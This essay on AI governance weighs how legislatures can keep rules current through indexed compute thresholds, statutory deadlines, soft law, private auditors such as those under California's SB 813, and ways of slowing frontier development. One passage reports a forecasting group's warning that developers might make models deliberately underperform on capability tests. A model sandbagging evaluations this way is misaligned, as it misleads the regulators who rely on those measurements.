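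Many specialists share this worry. When Ojanen and colleagues asked European experts in 2024 about AI's risks to democratic societies, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power and 46% about disinformation. They also ranked concentration of power in a few major companies among the top two emerging issues in AI governance. An agency that meets only some of Tucker's conditions might still be more accountable than a company whose main obligations are to its investors.

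This reply exposes a gap in applying Tucker's test to frontier AI. When he recommends leaving a task under political control, he assumes that politicians already control it. In the United States, no federal official has clear authority over the safety of frontier models, so the alternative to an imperfect regulator may be a private decision that could harm millions of people who had no say in it.

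The fact that companies are unelected can't justify giving officials power over every model. A company decides only what it will do itself, while a regulator can compel everyone in an industry. Free societies usually let people act unless a law forbids it, and they expect elected representatives to decide what to forbid. The difference between a company's choice and a regulator's matters less when the company could impose a catastrophe on other people, but it matters a great deal for ordinary products.

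The reply also supports regulation in general more than an unelected regulator. A statute imposing a broad duty of care would limit companies' freedom, and so would an elected official with power to enforce it. Someone arguing for an agency has to show that these options would be too slow or too clumsy for the danger in question.

The case for delegation also depends on why the legislature hasn't acted. If members considered a rule and voted against it, an agency that imposed it anyway would be overruling elected representatives, even if they chose badly. But if most members support a rule and only procedure is holding it up, companies are deciding by default, and a narrow delegation would bring the result closer to what elected representatives want.

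## Can rules keep up without weakening elected control?

Legislators can keep rules more current without giving officials much new discretion, mainly by writing future changes into the statute. For example, a statute can lower a compute threshold on a schedule, or put a strict rule into effect if an agency misses its deadline. Soft law and private verification are more flexible, but they tend to move decisions further from voters. Slowing the technology would give legislatures more time, though someone would have to decide how much and for how long.

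### Thresholds that move by themselves

A statute can *index* a number by tying it to a formula or a published statistic, so that the number changes without a new vote or rule. US merger law does this. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and wait before completing it. The main threshold was originally $15 million, and Congress left it there for 24 years. By 2000, officials were receiving nearly 5,000 notifications a year. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005, in line with gross national product. By 2025 it was $126.4 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only calculates the adjustment, so companies have little reason to lobby it over the threshold.

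The weakness is that national product measures the size of the economy, which has no fixed relation to the harm a merger does. In 2021 the FTC reported that five large technology companies had made 616 acquisitions outside the notification rules in ten years.

An AI index would be harder to design, because nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. But a rough index can still work better than a fixed threshold. Suppose a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and divides it by three each year. The table compares it with a fixed threshold after two years, across Anson Ho's range of estimates.

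| True yearly fall in compute needed | Fixed threshold | Threshold indexed to fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 times too high | 2.25 times too low |
| 3-fold | 9 times too high | Correct |
| 10-fold | 100 times too high | 11 times too high |
| 50-fold | 2,500 times too high | 278 times too high |

The indexed threshold is closer whenever the true yearly factor is above √3 (about 1.7), as it is across the whole range. An agency or legislature would still have to correct the threshold, but by much less. Legislators would also have to decide in advance what the threshold should track.

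They could instead tie the threshold to measured progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, recommends that the government learn to measure frontier capabilities reliably. It suggests using a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests. The group warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform. A handful of developers could distort an AI index, whereas a merging company can do little to change national product. Whoever chose the tests would also have some of the discretion that indexing is supposed to remove.

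### Defaults for late agencies

*Statutory defaults* are rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. The best-known are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which Congress passed after years of delay at the EPA. The EPA had to decide which hazardous wastes companies could bury and what treatment each one needed first. Its deadline for the last big group was 8 May 1990. If it had no rule for a waste by then, nobody could put that waste in the ground.

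These provisions, known as "hammers", worked fairly well. The EPA missed some of the earlier deadlines, which carried a milder default, but signed the last major rule on the day it was due. Companies usually gain from delay, but here they needed the agency to finish. The weakness was haste, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of that last rule.

The default that applies when an agency misses its deadline affects whether companies want it to act. California's SB 1047 would have kept its original thresholds if the agency was late, so any company that benefited from an outdated threshold would have had reason to encourage delay. If the threshold had instead fallen tenfold when the deadline passed, the same company would have wanted the agency to act on time.

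Kornbluh sees defaults as a way to "hold the agency to the law" now that presidents can dismiss most agency heads. She would also allow lawsuits by citizens and enforcement by state attorneys general. A default takes effect even if the president wants the agency to do nothing, but a president who dislikes the default can block it by having the agency adopt a weak rule just before the deadline. Congress could guard against that by writing a minimum standard into the statute.

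The legislature can always change a default date, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties. The change may have disappointed supporters of those duties, but elected representatives made the decision.

### Emergency orders that expire

A legislature could also let officials issue orders that take effect at once but lapse unless it confirms them. The US government used a power of this kind against drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Chemists had been making small changes to the fentanyl molecule to produce drugs that weren't yet banned, much as Nvidia later redesigned its chips to fit under export limits. On 6 February 2018, 39 days after giving notice, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole family of fentanyl-related substances, which it defined by chemical structure.

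The order could last two years. Congress extended it on the day it was due to expire, extended it several more times, and made the ban permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the original order. The Supreme Court had upheld the underlying emergency power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

The agency acted quickly and Congress made the final decision, but the temporary ban lasted seven years. Critics objected throughout that the ban covered untested substances, some of which might be harmless or medically useful. Few members of Congress wanted to be blamed for letting a fentanyl ban lapse, so they kept extending it without resolving that objection.

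An AI order might have the opposite problem. If an agency lowered a compute threshold for six months after a breakthrough in training, developers could defeat the order by keeping Congress from voting before it expired. In the EU, delegated acts stand unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the burden is on opponents to act. A law could reduce the risk of deadlock by guaranteeing a vote before the order expires.

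### Soft law

Gary Marchant prefers to avoid binding rules altogether. In his 2021 case for soft law, he recalls being told about 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Guidelines are easier to try out and abandon than laws, and they can apply across borders.

His best example of soft law that is enforced is stem cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the leading journals must show that they followed agreed standards. The main international guidelines date from 2006, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised them in 2016 and 2021. The 2021 revision also shows the democratic drawback, because the society relaxed its own long-standing 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory without asking any voters. Britain's Parliament had put the same limit into statute in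 1990.

Most soft law for AI has no such enforcement. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 AI programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The programmes that worked better had credible indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. An AI developer doesn't need a journal's permission to sell a model, so the pressure would have to come from elsewhere. Marchant suggests insurers, who can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts, which can treat an established guideline as the standard of care.

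Either could make soft law effective, but companies would then have to follow rules that no legislature had approved. Governments set up more of the programmes than any other type of body, so officials are involved, but they can issue guidelines without the public comment and court review that a binding rule would require. Soft law that companies are free to ignore raises the fewest problems of legitimacy, but it also has the least effect.

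### Private verifiers

Private verifiers could give voluntary standards more force. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that AI needs both rules and new institutions to produce them. One such institution is a *regulatory market*, in which private companies develop and deliver regulatory services. Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2019 in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Developers must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods.

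*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government has authorised. If a body found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants several private bodies to try different approaches. Developers might choose the most lenient body, so the proposal includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers.

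Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from a few approved private firms in its rules for brokers. The companies selling bonds paid for most ratings and could hire a different agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

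California has tried a cautious version. SB 813 began in March 2025 as a plan to give developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). Another early version gave developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

By June 2026 the bill had dropped both and instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards and review them every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes two complaints about who would control the commission. The campaign group Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members, and the bill's author agreed to let it appoint two. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that the commission's standards might influence companies without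 going through notice and comment. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had promised standards from experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. The agency has until 1 January 2028, more than a year after the signing, to write the criteria for designating them. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

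The safeguards against conflicts of interest are fairly weak. A verifier can accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That condition would not have solved the problem with credit ratings, because the rating firms also wanted to be hired again. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit.

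SB 813 transfers little power, but it may affect court cases. If an AI system causes harm, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that the bill didn't say who identifies a standard or how. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy officially voluntary audits. The first objection is a good one because the state must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and a standard from such a group could sway a jury even if no official had adopted it as a rule.

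In July 2026, Illinois made yearly independent audits mandatory for major frontier developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The auditors check whether a developer has complied with duties that legislators wrote. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having licensed verifiers also judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Checking compliance leaves the main decisions with the legislature, but judging adequacy means deciding how much risk is acceptable. A private firm has a weaker claim to make that decision than an agency does, because neither voters nor the president can remove its managers.

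Hadfield also proposes a registry that would rely less on unelected bodies. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, so a registration threshold that was somewhat too low would mean little more than extra paperwork for companies. Legislators would learn more about what they might need to regulate. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and officials could halt its use by suspending the registration. The statute would need to set clear limits on that power.

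### AI that helps write the rules

Agencies might also use AI to speed up their own work. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find regulations to repeal. The federal housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

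Drafting takes so long that using AI for it could save a lot of time. AI can also sort hundreds of thousands of public comments, but it can't settle a dispute between departments or stop a company from suing. It also makes comments easier to produce. New York's Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules were fake, and chatbots can now word each fake comment differently.

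The deeper concern is that officials would pass some of the power a legislature delegated to them on to a machine. Caputo, who has considered letting AI set thresholds, treats this as a delegation that needs its own justification. American courts already limit some transfers of delegated power. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outside bodies unless Congress allowed it. An AI system that an agency rents from a private company doesn't clearly fit either category.

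Administrative law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were less worried in 2017. They argued that agencies could use machine learning within existing law if officials chose its goals, because an algorithm would then resemble a measuring instrument. Their argument is persuasive for estimating a model's training compute or grouping similar comments. It is less persuasive for drafting rules, because drafting involves many small choices that a busy official may not notice. Courts also require agencies to give reasons so that officials think a decision through. If AI produces 200 pages of good reasons after the decision, a judge may wrongly conclude that officials did so.

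### Slowing the technology

If law can't speed up enough, the remaining option is to slow AI down. Marchant was pessimistic about this, but there are a few precedents, the best known from genetic engineering. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely observed it until scientists agreed on safety precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. But the field was small, and few companies had money at stake.

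The amount of slowing that law needs depends on how fast the legislature is. Suppose people can tolerate a compute threshold that becomes three times too high before anyone revises it. If a revision takes *T* years, the compute needed for a given ability can fall each year by at most a factor of

3^(1/T).

The limit is a factor of about 1.4 a year for a legislature that needs 39 months, as the EU did for the AI Act. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, so gains would have to slow to about a seventh of their present rate. For a legislature that needs eight months, as the EU did for the Digital Omnibus, the limit is about fivefold a year, and gains would have to slow by only 30%. A modest slowdown could therefore be enough if legislators also became much faster.

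Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). He asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety, which would leave much of the decision about pace to the companies.

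Members of Congress wanted firmer limits. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban that a new Cabinet-level department would enforce. Representative Ro Khanna planned to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Futures Project has worked out four ways to slow American developers, and suggests starting with the simplest:

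1. *A temporary pause.* Companies would have to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers.
2. *Quotas for compute.* Companies might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used that share to improve its models would also be helping its competitors.
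3. *Older models for AI research.* Companies could use a model to help with AI research only some months after its training ended, perhaps nine.
4. *A limit on risk.* Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

The group thinks the limit on risk would be the best option if the government carried it out well, but it is also the option furthest from democratic control. In the group's example, each company could run a risk of about 1% a month. If three companies did that for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The group calls such a limit "enormously high" but chose it because it thinks going at full speed would be worse. Few decisions belong more clearly with elected representatives. The group also warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it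 disliked, which would be harder with a quota that applied equally to every company.

The nine-month rule is a more promising answer to the pacing problem because it becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to revise a number. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long as that of a nine-month-old model, and if they double every 3.6 months, it is almost six times as long. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as help with AI research.

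California may try something similar. On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that his office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* calls a first. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers could use for recursive self-improvement. These developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models, and publish monthly reports for independent evaluators to check. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

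Becker's bill would still delegate to an agency: the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both the cap and the waiting period every quarter. There is good reason for these adjustments, because a cap on a *share* of compute also goes out of date. If a company's total compute triples in a year and efficiency improves tenfold, the same share can do 30 times as much work. But unless legislators write the purpose of the limits into the statute, the officials adjusting them would be deciding how fast some of the world's most valuable companies may improve their products.

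The main objection to any national slowdown is international competition. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could take the lead, which might bring it military and economic advantages. The most capable models would then come from companies that American voters and legislators can't control. This is a serious objection even for people who think the technology is moving too fast.

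The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. This is because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. China might slow down too, and if it came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

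These replies support a short slowdown better than a long one. The estimate of a year is uncertain, and someone, probably the president, would have to judge when China was getting too close, using intelligence that voters and most legislators couldn't see. A state like California would be in an even weaker position because it can't negotiate a matching slowdown with China. If the estimate is right, a year would be long enough for a legislature that moved as fast as the EU did on the Digital Omnibus, but too short for most major federal rules.
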